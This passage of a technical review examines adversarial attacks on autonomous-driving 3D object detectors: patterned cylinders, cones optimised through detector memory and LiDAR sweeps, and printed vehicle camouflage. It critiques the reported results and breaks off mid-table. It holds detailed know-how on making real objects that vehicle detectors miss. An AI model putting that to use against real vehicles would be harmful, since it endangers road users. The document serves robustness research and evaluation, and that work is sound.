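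For BEVFormer-Base, memory lowers the NDS under attack from 0.1585 to 0.1445, although it greatly improves the clean score. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate in the memory. With memory, both BEVFormer models keep a smaller share of their clean score under attack. The share falls from 38 to 28 per cent for BEVFormer-Base and from 50 to 33 per cent for BEVFormer-Small, even though BEVFormer-Small's score under attack is higher with memory. These shares are rough, because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a small subset of nuScenes.

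Xie and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved BEVFormer's features from their normal values. When they altered every frame, this error was 0.11 in the first frame and 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When they altered only the eleventh frame, its error was 0.16 instead of 0.22. Errors carry over from earlier frames, but they seem to level off after a few frames.

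Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that memory made BEVFormer more resistant to patches that stay the same for a whole scene. Each of these patches had to work in every frame, whereas Xie and colleagues' attack could compute new noise for each frame. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that memory interferes with averaging gradients over many frames, which makes a universal pattern harder to optimise. If so, some of BEVFormer's apparent resistance comes from weak optimisation, and an attack with better gradients could overcome it.

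### Drawing the object into the history

In *SABER*, Li and colleagues choose the cylinder's position from the current frame and keep it fixed in all the earlier frames that the detector uses. The car's recorded movement then determines the cylinder's size and position in each image. At least for parked vehicles, this leaves the detector no clean earlier frames, because the cylinder stands beside the vehicle in every one. The attack works almost as well on BEVDet4D as on BEVDet.

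A moving vehicle, however, changes position relative to the cylinder between frames. At 36 km/h, a car travels five metres in the half second between two annotated nuScenes frames. If the cylinder is beside the car's rear corner now, it was just ahead of the front bumper half a second ago, and farther ahead before that. The older frames therefore show the car with no cylinder beside it, much like the clean frames in Xie and colleagues' test. Separate success rates for parked and moving vehicles would show whether these older frames help the detector.

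Li and colleagues describe where the cylinder stands in the earlier frames, but not whether they backpropagated through those frames. Their optimisation took 15.1 hours against BEVDet4D and 14.1 hours against BEVDet. Computing gradients through a second set of six images would normally add much more than an hour, so the gradients may have come only from the current frame.

Cui and colleagues include gradients from the earlier frames. They describe a detector with memory by two equations:

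h_j = Φ_hist(h_{j−1}, X_j(G), ξ_j), for j = 1, …, m

y = Φ_cur(h_m, X_t(G), ξ_t)

G is the cone, and X_j(G) is the set of six images from earlier frame j with the cone drawn in wherever the front camera would see it. ξ_j contains the ego vehicle's recorded position and the time. The memory starts at the detector's initial state h_0, and at each earlier frame Φ_hist combines the images with the old memory h_{j−1} to produce the new memory h_j. After m earlier frames, Φ_cur combines the memory with the current images X_t(G) to produce the prediction y.

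In BEVFormer, each cell of the new map gathers features from nearby places in both the shifted old map and the current grid of queries. The network learns which places to sample, so it can follow objects that have moved. Zhiqi Li and colleagues, who designed BEVFormer, report that this also helps it detect heavily occluded objects.

Cui and colleagues reset the detector's memory and recompute the whole history for every position of the cone. Each position needs its own history, even for the same current frame, because moving the cone changes where it would have appeared in all the earlier images.

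### Gradients through every earlier update

The attacker's loss L depends on the current prediction, which depends on the cone's colours in two ways. The colours appear directly in the current images, and they have also affected the memory. The chain rule gives one term for the current frame and one for each earlier frame:

∂L/∂G = (∂L/∂X_t)(∂X_t/∂G) + sum over j of (∂L/∂h_m)(∂h_m/∂h_j)(∂h_j/∂X_j)(∂X_j/∂G)

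The factor ∂h_m/∂h_j is the product of the derivatives of all the memory updates after frame j. Computing it means keeping or recomputing the intermediate results of every frame, which takes a lot of storage or computing time for a history of about 20 frames.

A method called stop-gradient needs less computation and leaves out the sum. The program still draws the adversarial cone into every earlier frame and runs the detector on all of them, but it treats the resulting memory as a constant when it adjusts the colours.

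The simplified detector from the first example shows how the two methods can disagree. The current frame has a weight of 0.5 in its memory, the frame before has 0.25, and the one before that has 0.125. Suppose a darker stripe lowers the evidence of the cone by 0.02 in the current frame but raises it by 0.03 in each of the two earlier frames, where the cone is farther away. Stop-gradient considers only the first effect and darkens the stripe. The full gradient includes all three:

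0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.125 × 0.03 = +0.00125

The darker stripe would make the cone slightly easier to detect overall, so the full method makes it lighter.

The stop-gradient method is close to how BEVFormer is trained. Zhiqi Li and colleagues trained it on four frames at a time, the current one and three random ones from the previous two seconds, and computed no gradients through the three earlier frames. An attack that reuses this procedure unchanged would therefore use the stop-gradient method.

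For BEVFormer, the loss is a smooth version of the highest cone score near the target:

τ × log(sum of exp(x/τ)), with τ = 0.25

Here x is a candidate box's raw score for "traffic cone", before the detector converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. For two boxes with raw scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives 2.005, so lowering the weaker score barely changes the result. *SABER*'s confidence term, by contrast, can fall while the highest score stays the same. Cui and colleagues average two versions of the formula, one limited to boxes within two metres of the cone and one that gives distant boxes less weight.

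### How much does the history contribute?

Cui and colleagues placed the cone 6.5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle at three sideways positions in each of 150 scenes from the nuScenes validation set. They kept the 181 placements, from 86 scenes, where BEVFormer, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction all recognised the unaltered cone. The target score is the detector's highest confidence in a cone within one metre of the true position, or zero if it detects none. An attack succeeds if it brings the score below 0.3.

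One cone was optimised with each method, and both cones were tested on BEVFormer. Each comparison kept the current image the same and changed only the cone's colours in the earlier frames. "Clean history" means the earlier frames show the original cone.

| Optimisation | Score, clean history | Score, adversarial history | Success, clean history | Success, adversarial history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
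| Stop-gradient | 0.229 | 0.125 | 72.9% | 84.0% |
| Full gradients | 0.239 | 0.103 | 71.3% | 85.6% |

For the cone optimised with full gradients, changing the history lowers the score from 0.239 to 0.103 and adds 26 successful placements. The current image is identical, so the difference must come from the memory. This is good evidence that clean earlier frames protect BEVFormer, and that an object present across frames weakens that protection.

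Unaltered earlier frames give only limited protection. With the original cone in every frame, the average score is 0.793. Changing the cone in the current frame alone lowers it to 0.239, about 80 per cent of the total drop. Changing it in the earlier frames as well accounts for the other 20 per cent. A test with adversarial earlier frames and an unaltered current frame would show whether this split depends on the order in which the frames are changed.

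Full gradients help less than having the cone in the history. With an adversarial history, they lower the score from 0.125 to 0.103 (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.006 to 0.040). They raise the success rate by only 1.7 percentage points, or three placements. The interval for that increase, −1.7 to +5.5 points, includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that full gradients hide the cone more often. Neither interval accounts for differences between optimisation runs.

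With a clean history, the ranking reverses and stop-gradient does slightly better. This fits the stripe example, because full gradients can give up some effect in the current frame for a larger effect through the memory, which helps only if the earlier frames also show the altered cone. The reversal makes it more plausible that full gradients work as intended, even though their benefit is small.

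The benefit may be small partly because the cone appears tiny in many of the earlier images. With a focal length of 1,266 pixels, a 70-centimetre cone would appear about 136 pixels tall at 6.5 metres. If the ego vehicle drives at 36 km/h, the cone would have been 26.5 metres away two seconds earlier and only 33 pixels tall. BEVFormer is trained on only about two seconds of history, so frames older than that may have little influence on its prediction. Testing histories of different lengths would settle this.

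The exact size of the effect is less certain because the camera images lack an occlusion check. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to hiding a car, because most of a car's pixels are unaltered in every frame and keep adding evidence to the memory. A researcher could run a direct test with *SABER*'s cylinder by keeping the patterned version in the current frame and swapping it for the plain one in earlier frames.

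### Past LiDAR sweeps need their own measurements

The fusion detectors BEVFusion and DeepInteraction use earlier LiDAR sweeps but only the current camera images. BEVFusion combines the current sweep with the nine before it, and DeepInteraction uses the ten before it, which covers roughly half a second. The software labels each older point with its age and shifts it to cancel the ego vehicle's motion, so a stationary object collects more points with every sweep.

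Adding a cone to this history takes more than copying its points. The LiDAR has 32 lasers, each fixed at a different vertical angle and tracing a ring around the car. Suppose the scanner is 1.8 metres above the road and one ring hits a cone 6.5 metres away at a height of 40 centimetres. One sweep earlier, at 36 km/h, the car was half a metre farther back, and the same ring hit the cone at about 29 centimetres. Neighbouring rings are about 15 centimetres apart at this distance, so successive sweeps fill in the gaps between them. Copying the current points into past sweeps adds points only at the same heights.

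Cui and colleagues therefore regenerate the points for each sweep. They work out where the cone was relative to the LiDAR at that moment and render its depth from there. The renderer measures depth along one forward axis, whereas a LiDAR measures distance along each beam, so the program converts one into the other:

distance along the beam = depth / cosine of the angle between the beam and the forward axis

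If a beam 20 degrees off the axis hits a surface at a depth of 6 metres, the distance along the beam is 6 / 0.94 ≈ 6.4 metres. The program then adds noise of about two centimetres, drops some points at random and removes recorded background points that the cone would hide. It shifts the sweep into the current frame only after these steps.

Cui and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing three constructions on BEVFusion, using the same original cone and the same recoloured and reshaped cone in each.

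| Where the cone's LiDAR points appear | Original cone | Altered cone | Drop in score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current sweep only | 0.327 | 0.191 | 0.136 | 77.9% |
| Current points copied into past sweeps | 0.395 | 0.246 | 0.149 | 58.6% |
| New points for each past sweep | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 82.3% |

Even before any attack, BEVFusion's confidence in the original cone is 26 per cent lower when the cone appears only in the current sweep. This makes sense because the detector learned from data in which solid objects have points in every sweep.

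The altered cone scores about the same whether its points are inserted into only the current sweep or new points are inserted into each sweep, and the interval for the difference includes zero. But the drop from the original cone's score is almost twice as large with new points for each sweep. Inserting the cone into only the current sweep would therefore give a realistic score for the altered cone but greatly underestimate the attack's effect.

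Success rates can also overstate an attack's effect. Cui and colleagues count successes over the same 181 placements in every row, although they selected these using new points for each sweep. With current-sweep points, the original cone averages 0.327, just above the threshold of 0.3, so BEVFusion probably missed it in many placements even without the attack. The 77.9 per cent success rate therefore likely includes failures that the attack didn't cause.

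Copied points give a success rate 24 percentage points lower than new ones (interval 15 to 33). Part of this gap may arise because Cui and colleagues generated new points for each sweep when choosing the cone's shape, so the shape suits that construction best. This doesn't affect the differences between the original cone's scores.

### Which sensor matters for which detector?

Colour alone has little effect on BEVFusion. Across 166 placements, the recoloured cone succeeded in 22.9 per cent, the reshaped cone in 60.2 per cent, and a cone with both changes in 80.7 per cent. The first figure may overstate the effect of colour, because the average score fell only slightly and a small drop is enough to push a weak detection below 0.3.

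Cui and colleagues chose the new shape by testing candidates instead of using gradients, because the simulated LiDAR includes steps, such as dropping points, that have no useful derivative. They tested 12 versions of a smooth bulge, which differed in height, width and direction. They kept the base fixed and moved no point on the surface more than 10 centimetres. Because they tested so few shapes, the results probably understate what a change of shape could do.

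Reshaping a cone changes its camera images as well as its LiDAR points, so the success rates alone can't separate the effects of the two changes. Cui and colleagues therefore fed the detectors mixed inputs, such as images of the altered cone with LiDAR points from the original. No real cone could produce this combination, but testing it shows which sensor each detector depends on.

| Images | LiDAR | BEVFusion score | BEVFusion successes | DeepInteraction score | DeepInteraction successes |
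|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.443 | – | 0.543 | – |
| Altered | Original | 0.372 | 44 of 180 | 0.049 | 181 of 181 |
| Original | Altered | 0.241 | 116 of 180 | 0.366 | 51 of 181 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.180 | 148 of 180 | 0.017 | 181 of 181 |

BEVFusion relies mostly on LiDAR to find the cone, while DeepInteraction relies mostly on the camera. DeepInteraction missed the cone in every placement when only the images changed, even though the LiDAR points were still those of an ordinary cone. Adding LiDAR therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a painted object, because the protection depends on how much the network relies on each sensor. A tester can find this out by changing one input at a time.

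### Other angles and distances

A moving car also sees the cone from changing directions. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a cone for each detector, placing it 6.5 metres ahead and turning it by −30, 0 or +30 degrees, and then tested it in other poses. The table shows the average scores for the altered cones, using the mean of both directions for turns and sideways shifts.

| Detector | Facing ahead, 6.5 m | Turned 15° | Turned 30° | Turned 45° | 1 m sideways | 5 m away | 10 m away |
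|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.009 |
| BEVFusion | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.347 | 0.167 |
| BEVFormer | 0.068 | 0.207 | 0.185 | 0.532 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.596 |

The DeepInteraction cone works in every pose. BEVFusion's score hardly changes as the cone turns, as one would expect from a detector that relies little on the cone's colours. The score falls at 10 metres, but Cui and colleagues give no scores for an unaltered cone in these poses, so the drop may only mean that a distant cone is harder to recognise.

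At 45 degrees, as at 10 metres, BEVFormer again detects the cone optimised against it. Training the cone at three angles instead of only at zero degrees still lowered BEVFormer's score at 45 degrees by 0.28, but raised it slightly when the cone faced straight ahead and by 0.09 at 10 metres.

The failure at 10 metres exposes a limit of the objective, which does not require BEVFormer to miss the cone in earlier frames. Cui and colleagues compute the loss only from the current prediction, so earlier frames affect it only through the memory. A car at 36 km/h travels from 10 to 6.5 metres in about a third of a second, so BEVFormer could detect the cone with fair confidence and miss it a moment later. To hide the cone during the whole approach, the optimiser would have to sum the loss over every frame, as Zhu and colleagues did for their scene-long patches, while also sending gradients through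 the memory.

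## How large is the effect, and what weakness explains it?

In the main *SABER* test, patterned cylinders lowered the mAP of three BEV detectors by 36 to 42 per cent, compared with plain cylinders in the same places. Li and colleagues (CVPR 2026) optimised a separate cylinder for each detector and tested it on frames they hadn't used to optimise it. The scores below include occlusion handling.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Init mAP | Adv mAP | Clean NDS | Init NDS | Adv NDS |
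|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.3086 | 0.2754 | 0.1597 | 0.3942 | 0.3682 | 0.2668 |
| BEVDet4D | 0.3138 | 0.2883 | 0.1838 | 0.4471 | 0.4268 | 0.3355 |
| BEVFormer | 0.3703 | 0.3520 | 0.2097 | 0.4784 | 0.4654 | 0.3398 |

The plain grey cylinder (Init) controls for ordinary occlusion and for the detector's reaction to any unfamiliar post beside a car. It lowers mAP by 11 per cent for BEVDet, 8 per cent for BEVDet4D and 5 per cent for BEVFormer. The much larger drop from Init to Adv comes from the optimisation, mostly of the colours.

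For BEVDet without occlusion handling, Li and colleagues correctly report a 41.4 per cent drop in NDS, but their figure of 55.6 per cent for mAP is wrong. The fall from 0.2625 to 0.1298 is a drop of 50.6 per cent. Measuring from the clean score gives 57.9 per cent, so a different baseline doesn't explain the error. The 44.0 per cent drop in mAP they give for *Adv3D* matches its scores, so the cylinder leads *Adv3D* by about 7 percentage points, not 12.

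### Missing cars and misplaced boxes

A lower mAP can mean that a detector misses cars or that it puts their boxes in the wrong place. Comparing average precision at different matching distances helps separate the two. The table shows what share of its average precision for cars each detector loses when the patterned cylinder replaces the plain one, with occlusion handled.

| Detector | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit | 2 m limit | 4 m limit |
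|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 72% | 54% | 46% | 41% |
| BEVDet4D | 78% | 58% | 49% | 38% |
| BEVFormer | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |

If the pattern only moved boxes by a metre or so, the loss would almost vanish at the 4-metre limit. For BEVDet and BEVDet4D, about 40 per cent remains, so many cars probably have no usable box, although false detections also lower these scores. BEVFormer loses much less at 4 metres, which suggests that misplaced boxes cause most of its loss at the strictest limit.

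The 0.5 metres in the 0.5-metre score is a limit in the nuScenes matching rule, so the scores don't show how far a car is from the ego vehicle. The paper's supplement misreads the 0.5-metre score as the precision for vehicles within 0.5 metres of the sensor, and concludes that the attack is especially dangerous at close range.

### How much does one object do?

These results come from scenes with up to 15 cylinders, each beside a vehicle, so they don't show what a single roadside object would do. A vehicle in a dense row of parked cars may have its own cylinder at one corner and its neighbours' cylinders nearby. The overall success rate counts the vehicle as lost no matter which cylinder caused the failure.

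A second experiment comes closer to testing a single object. Li and colleagues placed one to ten cylinders at random positions 7 to 27 metres from the ego vehicle, always in full view, and ran BEVDet on the resulting scenes.

| Number of cylinders | mAP, plain | mAP, patterned | Drop due to pattern | ASR (IoU limit 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2999 | 0.2433 | 19% | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.2811 | 0.1611 | 43% | 0.300 |
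| 5 | 0.2631 | 0.1085 | 59% | 0.401 |
| 7 | 0.2429 | 0.0711 | 71% | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.2147 | 0.0342 | 84% | 0.793 |

One cylinder makes BEVDet miss about one in six of the vehicles it would otherwise detect. This rate is far below the 0.454 success rate in the main test, but it is large for a single post because it is averaged over vehicles on every side of the car. The cylinder was also unobstructed and fairly close to the cameras, so the rate would probably be lower for a post at an arbitrary place on a street.

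Up to 15 cylinders standing beside vehicles cut mAP by 51 per cent even without occlusion handling, but ten randomly placed cylinders do more damage. A likely reason is that many vehicles in the main test are far away, so cylinders beside them cover few pixels in the image.

The ten cylinders also impair the detection of objects other than vehicles. An mAP of 0.0342 over ten object classes means that no class can have an average precision above 0.342. In *The Meeseeks Mesh*, barriers scored 0.451 when the patterned cylinders stood beside vehicles. The randomly placed cylinders must therefore have disrupted barrier detection too, although the confidence and box terms of the loss concern only vehicles.

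### Distance from the target

The cylinder still works when it stands a few metres from a vehicle. Li and colleagues optimised one at a gap of 0.5 metres, then tested it at gaps from 0.1 to 3 metres, accounting for occlusion. At 0.5 metres, the pattern lowered BEVDet's mAP by 42 per cent and had an ASR of 0.444 at an IoU threshold of 0.3. At 3 metres, the drop was 36 per cent and the ASR was 0.404.

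This slow decline makes the cylinder easier to use as a test object, because its exact position matters little. The decline is weaker evidence of how far one cylinder's influence reaches, because all the cylinders in a scene moved together. A cylinder that moves three metres away from one parked car may end up closer to the next.

Small differences in ASR also call for caution. When Li and colleagues optimised a separate cylinder for each of five gaps between 0.1 and 1 metre, four had an ASR between 0.444 and 0.457. The one for 0.7 metres reached 0.518, although its mAP was similar to the others'. There is no obvious reason for 0.7 metres to differ, so repeating an optimisation could plausibly change the ASR by several percentage points.

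### Distance from the ego vehicle

The attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply with the target's distance from the ego vehicle. The table gives the ASR against BEVDet at an IoU threshold of 0.3.

| Attack | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SABER* cylinder | 0.366 | 0.781 | 0.929 |
| *Adv3D* car | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.536 |

Distant vehicles are easier to lose because they are small in the image, which gives the detector less evidence of them, and because a fixed IoU limit is much stricter at long range. A correctly sized box for a 4.5-metre car falls below an IoU of 0.3 once it is about 2.4 metres too far forward or back. If the car is driving straight ahead of the cameras, that takes a 16 per cent error in estimated distance at 15 metres but only a 5 per cent error at 50 metres. Some distant vehicles counted as lost may therefore have a box that is only slightly wrong for the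 purpose of driving.

The long-range figures are probably also based on few vehicles. Li and colleagues don't state whether they handled occlusion in this test. If they did, at least 79 per cent of the detected vehicles must have been within 20 metres for the three rates to average to the overall rate of 0.454.

What this means for braking depends on speed. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

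where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 23 metres from 50 km/h and 52 metres from 80 km/h.

Suppose the detector misses a stationary vehicle until it is 20 metres away. At 30 km/h the ego vehicle can still stop with 10 metres to spare. At 50 km/h it hits the other vehicle at about 22 km/h, and at 80 km/h at about 71 km/h. Long-range failures therefore matter little in slow traffic but a great deal on faster roads. However, the example assumes that the detector misses the vehicle in every frame of the approach. The success rates come from separate frames, so they don't measure how often a vehicle stays undetected for several seconds.

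### Does one pattern fool several detectors?

Li and colleagues also tested each cylinder on all three detectors. The table shows how much mAP each cylinder removes compared with a plain one, without occlusion handling. Each row is a detector they tested, and each column is the detector they used to optimise the cylinder.

| Detector under test | Optimised on BEVDet | Optimised on BEVDet4D | Optimised on BEVFormer |
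|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 51% | 46% | 29% |
| BEVDet4D | 39% | 44% | 33% |
| BEVFormer | 17% | 17% | 51% |

(The supplement lists 0.2734 for BEVDet4D with plain cylinders and the main paper 0.2799. The table uses the main paper's score, and the other would change the drops by less than two percentage points.)

The patterns transfer well between BEVDet and BEVDet4D, but BEVDet4D is BEVDet with a memory of one earlier frame, so this is weak evidence of a shared flaw. BEVFormer has a different design, and cylinders optimised on the other two detectors have only a third of the effect on it that a cylinder optimised on BEVFormer has. The BEVFormer cylinder transfers better to the other two, possibly because BEVFormer's larger input images lead to a pattern that also survives at lower resolution. Li and colleagues conclude that the cylinders consistently exploit weaknesses common to all three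 detectors, which overstates the results for BEVFormer.

Earlier work by Xie and colleagues supports this. They optimised universal patches, pasted directly over the targets, and found that patches made for BEVDet and BEVDepth transferred poorly, while those made for FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which process one image at a time, transferred best. One patch made for FCOS3D lowered the mAP of PETR, a multi-camera detector, by more than 70 per cent compared with a random patch of the same size. An attacker without access to a BEV detector might therefore do better to start from a single-image model.

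The main experiment has a grey baseline but no cylinder with random colours, so it can't show whether the detector reacts to the optimised pattern or to any brightly coloured post. For BEVFormer, the transfer results are a rough substitute for a random-colour test. Cylinders made for other detectors are just as conspicuous but remove only 17 per cent of its mAP, so bright colours alone probably explain at most a third of the effect. For BEVDet the corresponding drop is 29 per cent, more than half of the white-box effect, so testing a random pattern would be more useful there.

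### Is the cylinder stronger than other attacks?

Li and colleagues compare their cylinder with two earlier attacks, but neither comparison isolates the quality of the pattern. *Adv3D* puts two cars at random places in each view, while *SABER* puts a cylinder beside each target. The *Adv3D* loss also covers every kind of object, so it isn't surprising that *Adv3D* hides fewer vehicles. Within 20 metres, where a failure leaves the least time to react, the two success rates are fairly close, at 0.366 and 0.300. A fair test would put equal numbers of both objects in the same places and optimise them with the same loss.

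The other comparison is with UAP, which puts a patch on the nearest vehicle in each view. The cylinder's lead at an IoU limit of 0.3 disappears once the program handles occlusion, and the choice of targets also favours the cylinder. The nearest vehicle is often within 20 metres, where the cylinder's ASR at that limit is only 0.366, compared with 0.514 for the patch on its targets. The invasive patch is therefore probably stronger on vehicles at similar distances, as one would expect from an attack that changes the vehicle's own appearance.

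### Do the detectors rely too much on context?

Li and colleagues attribute the cylinder's success to the detectors' use of context. A detector can learn which objects usually appear together and use this to interpret unclear images. For example, a blurred shape in a traffic lane is more likely to be a car than a piano. In their account, the detectors depend too heavily on such associations, so the cylinder makes a nearby vehicle seem less likely. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists this over-reliance among the study's results, but it is better described as a hypothesis.

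The drop from Init to Adv is the main argument that context matters, but it shows only that the pattern matters. A cylinder stands beside the vehicle in both conditions, and only its surface and a few centimetres of its shape differ. The drop would be evidence for context only if the pattern made the detector treat the cylinder as a different kind of object, one that rarely appears next to vehicles.

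The cylinder optimised on BEVFormer has markings that look like a pedestrian, and a cube optimised on BEVDet developed faces that look like pedestrians and edges that look like traffic cones. Based on these textures, Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned wrong associations because of gaps in the training data.

This is weak evidence, because people easily see figures in abstract patterns and an upright object two metres tall already has roughly the outline of a person. The detector's confidence in a pedestrian at the cylinder's position would be a better measure. BEVDet detected two pedestrians there in one photograph of a printed cylinder, but a single example doesn't show that the attack usually works this way. The proposed association is also odd, because pedestrians often stand beside parked cars in city traffic. A detector trained on such scenes is unlikely to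 learn to treat a pedestrian as evidence against a car.

The third piece of evidence comes from another photographed example, in which the cylinder was visible only in the right-hand camera but BEVDet's predictions changed erroneously in the left-hand view. This shows that the cylinder's influence isn't limited to the image that contains it, but not why.

### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that the optimised pattern produces unusually strong features, which disturb predictions wherever they spread through the network. BEVDet's later layers mix neighbouring cells of the shared map, so a disturbance can travel many metres, including into areas covered by another camera. If this is right, it doesn't matter what the cylinder looks like or which objects it normally stands beside.

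Zhu and colleagues found something similar with adversarial noise. They compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, which has the same image network but no BEV map. The noise changed the image features of both by nearly the same amount (normalised errors of 4.80 and 4.75), so any difference in robustness had to arise later. BEVFormer's map showed stronger activity in places without any object, and many false detections followed there. They attribute this to redundant features, since the map also stores values for all the empty space around the car. The evidence comes only from noise on every pixel and a few visualised examples, but it shows that an attack can disturb the map without any meaningful object.

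Several of the cylinder's own results fit this account better than the one about context:

- Randomly placed cylinders work very well, even though many of them don't stand beside a vehicle.
- The effect declines only slowly as the gap to the target grows to three metres.
- Ten cylinders disrupt almost every object class, including barriers.
- Transfer to BEVFormer is weak. All three detectors learned from the same nuScenes scenes, so a false association in the data should affect all of them.

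None of these points is decisive. For example, BEVFormer processes the pattern at a different resolution, which could weaken transfer even if the detectors shared a false association. Both explanations can also be partly true, because a network can only use context if features from one place influence predictions in another. The explanations differ in whether the effect depends on what usually stands beside a vehicle.

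To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of BEVDet on photographs with the same ordinary objects added, such as grey cylinders, pedestrians and traffic cones. The objects would stand beside vehicles in the first copy's training images and at least ten metres from any vehicle in the second's, at similar distances from the cameras in both. The researcher would then optimise a new cylinder against each copy and measure how much more it reduces detection performance than a plain cylinder does.

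If false associations explain the attack, the first copy should resist it much better, because it has learned that all these objects can appear next to a vehicle. If strong features spread through the network instead, the two copies should do about equally badly. The new cylinders are essential, since an old pattern might fail on either copy only because that copy's weights have changed.

Two other tests don't require retraining the detector. The first places a single cylinder and counts the vehicles it makes the detector miss, grouped by their distance from the cylinder. This would show how far its influence reaches. The second adds a penalty to the attack's loss whenever the detector reports a pedestrian or a traffic cone at the cylinder's position. If the attack works just as well with this penalty, the cylinder doesn't need to look like a pedestrian to the detector.

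### Does a BEV map make detectors weaker?

If disturbances spread through the shared map, detectors with a map might be easier to fool than those without one. Published findings on this conflict, and some papers misreport them. According to *The Meeseeks Mesh*, both Zhu's and Xie's groups found that BEV representations improve resistance to attack, and the final *SABER* paper makes a similar claim. But Zhu and colleagues concluded that BEV representations reduce resistance to attack. They found BEV detectors more robust only to ordinary image faults such as motion blur, under which BEVDet's mAP was 0.145, compared with 0.074 for the non-BEV detector FCOS3D.

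The table shows their results for ten-step PGD with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 1 out of 255.

| Detector | BEV map | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | NDS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 0.298 | 0.093 | 0.191 |
| DETR3D | No | 0.347 | 0.018 | 0.159 |
| BEVDet | Yes | 0.292 | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 0.332 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 0.370 | 0.016 | 0.117 |

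(The text of the paper gives BEVFormer's mAP under this attack as 6.3 per cent, but the detailed tables show that 6.3 is the result for the weaker single-step method.)

All three detectors with a bird's-eye-view map do worse on NDS than both detectors without one. On mAP, DETR3D does worse than BEVDet and BEVDepth, and only FCOS3D is clearly ahead. Image size doesn't explain FCOS3D's lead over BEVDet. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet on images twice as wide and high, its NDS under attack rose to 0.108, still well below FCOS3D's.

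Xie and colleagues separated attacks on the predicted category from attacks on the predicted box. They compared four detectors with the same type of image network and similar scores on clean images. They measured each detector's NDS under adversarial noise, averaged over several noise strengths.

| Detector | BEV map | Attack on category | Attack on box |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 0.154 | 0.110 |
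| PGD-Det | No | 0.170 | 0.111 |
| BEVDet | Yes | 0.112 | 0.141 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 0.144 | 0.169 |

Both detectors with a map do worse when the attack targets the category and better when it targets the box. Under the box attack, BEVDepth's score is 53 per cent higher than PGD-Det's. Zhu's group maximised the detectors' whole training loss, which includes errors in both category and position, so its results can't show an advantage that appears only when the attack ignores the category. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their summaries suggest.

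The advantage under box attacks may not come from the map. BEVDepth learns depth from LiDAR measurements during training, and Xie and colleagues find that accurate depth improves robustness. They also trained BEVDet and BEVDepth, but not FCOS3D and PGD-Det, with a method that shows the detector rare object classes more often. The same method raised DETR3D's NDS under attack by about 11 per cent. A gain of that size is too small to explain the whole gap, but the difference in training makes the comparison less reliable.

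Results from a stronger attack in the same study also support Zhu's conclusion. Under AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, BEVDet's NDS was 0.077, compared with 0.156 for FCOS3D and 0.170 for PGD-Det.

The groups also define BEV detectors differently. Xie's group includes DETR3D and PETR because they combine several cameras in 3D space, whereas Zhu's group requires an explicit map and so excludes DETR3D. DETR3D was among the most robust detectors in Xie's tests, so reclassifying it changes the averages for BEV and other detectors.

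The results on category attacks are more relevant to the *SABER* cylinder, because the cylinder works mostly by lowering the detector's confidence. Neither study finds that a map helps against such attacks. But the noise in these tests covers every image. In *Adv3D*, which uses an object in the scene as *SABER* does, detectors with a map lost no more performance than the others.

Li and colleagues tested their cylinder only on detectors with a map, so their results can't show whether the map is part of the problem. Optimising the same cylinder against FCOS3D and DETR3D, which have no map, would help answer this. FCOS3D processes each image separately, so a cylinder in the right-hand image can't affect its predictions for the left-hand one. If FCOS3D still lost as many vehicles near the cylinder as BEVDet does, most of the weakness would lie in the image network, which both kinds of detector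 use.

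## Does the effect survive real cameras and the rest of the driving system?

Some of these attacks work on real cameras, but the physical tests are small, and none of those with BEV detectors included a moving car that could brake. Evidence of how the attacks affect driving comes from separate experiments, mostly in simulators and with other kinds of perception models.

### A printed cylinder and a wrapped car

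Li and colleagues had only one camera for their physical test of the *SABER* cylinder. They set it on a tripod, moved it through six positions on a hexagon marked on the ground, and gave BEVDet the six photographs as if six cameras had taken them at once. Six extra photographs from slightly shifted positions helped them reconstruct where the camera had stood.

The results appear as example pictures, each comparing a grey cylinder with a patterned one. In one scene the pattern shifts the predicted box of a distant vehicle, and in another it makes the detector report a second car beside a real one. The pattern also works when a vehicle partly hides the cylinder. Turning the cylinder changes the type of error.

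These pictures show that a printed cylinder can disturb BEVDet, but Li and colleagues don't report how often it does. Each comparison also uses two sets of photographs taken at different times, so small changes in light or camera position could explain some of the differences. Photographing the grey cylinder twice would show how much the predictions change between sets even without a printed pattern.

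Li and colleagues found the printed cylinder less effective than the simulated one, but they did not measure the difference. They attribute it mainly to colour, since printing inks cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Their simulated test of the printable texture could not detect this loss because the program rendered the colours exactly as designed.

Lyu and colleagues ran a larger test of BEVCA, their camouflage designed to hide the vehicle it covers. They covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras in the nuScenes layout. They also photographed the car in normal paint and with the older CNCA camouflage. They collected 150 samples of each version from various distances and directions. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the normally painted car, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but misses the camouflaged one.

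| Detector | CNCA success | BEVCA success |
|---|---|---|
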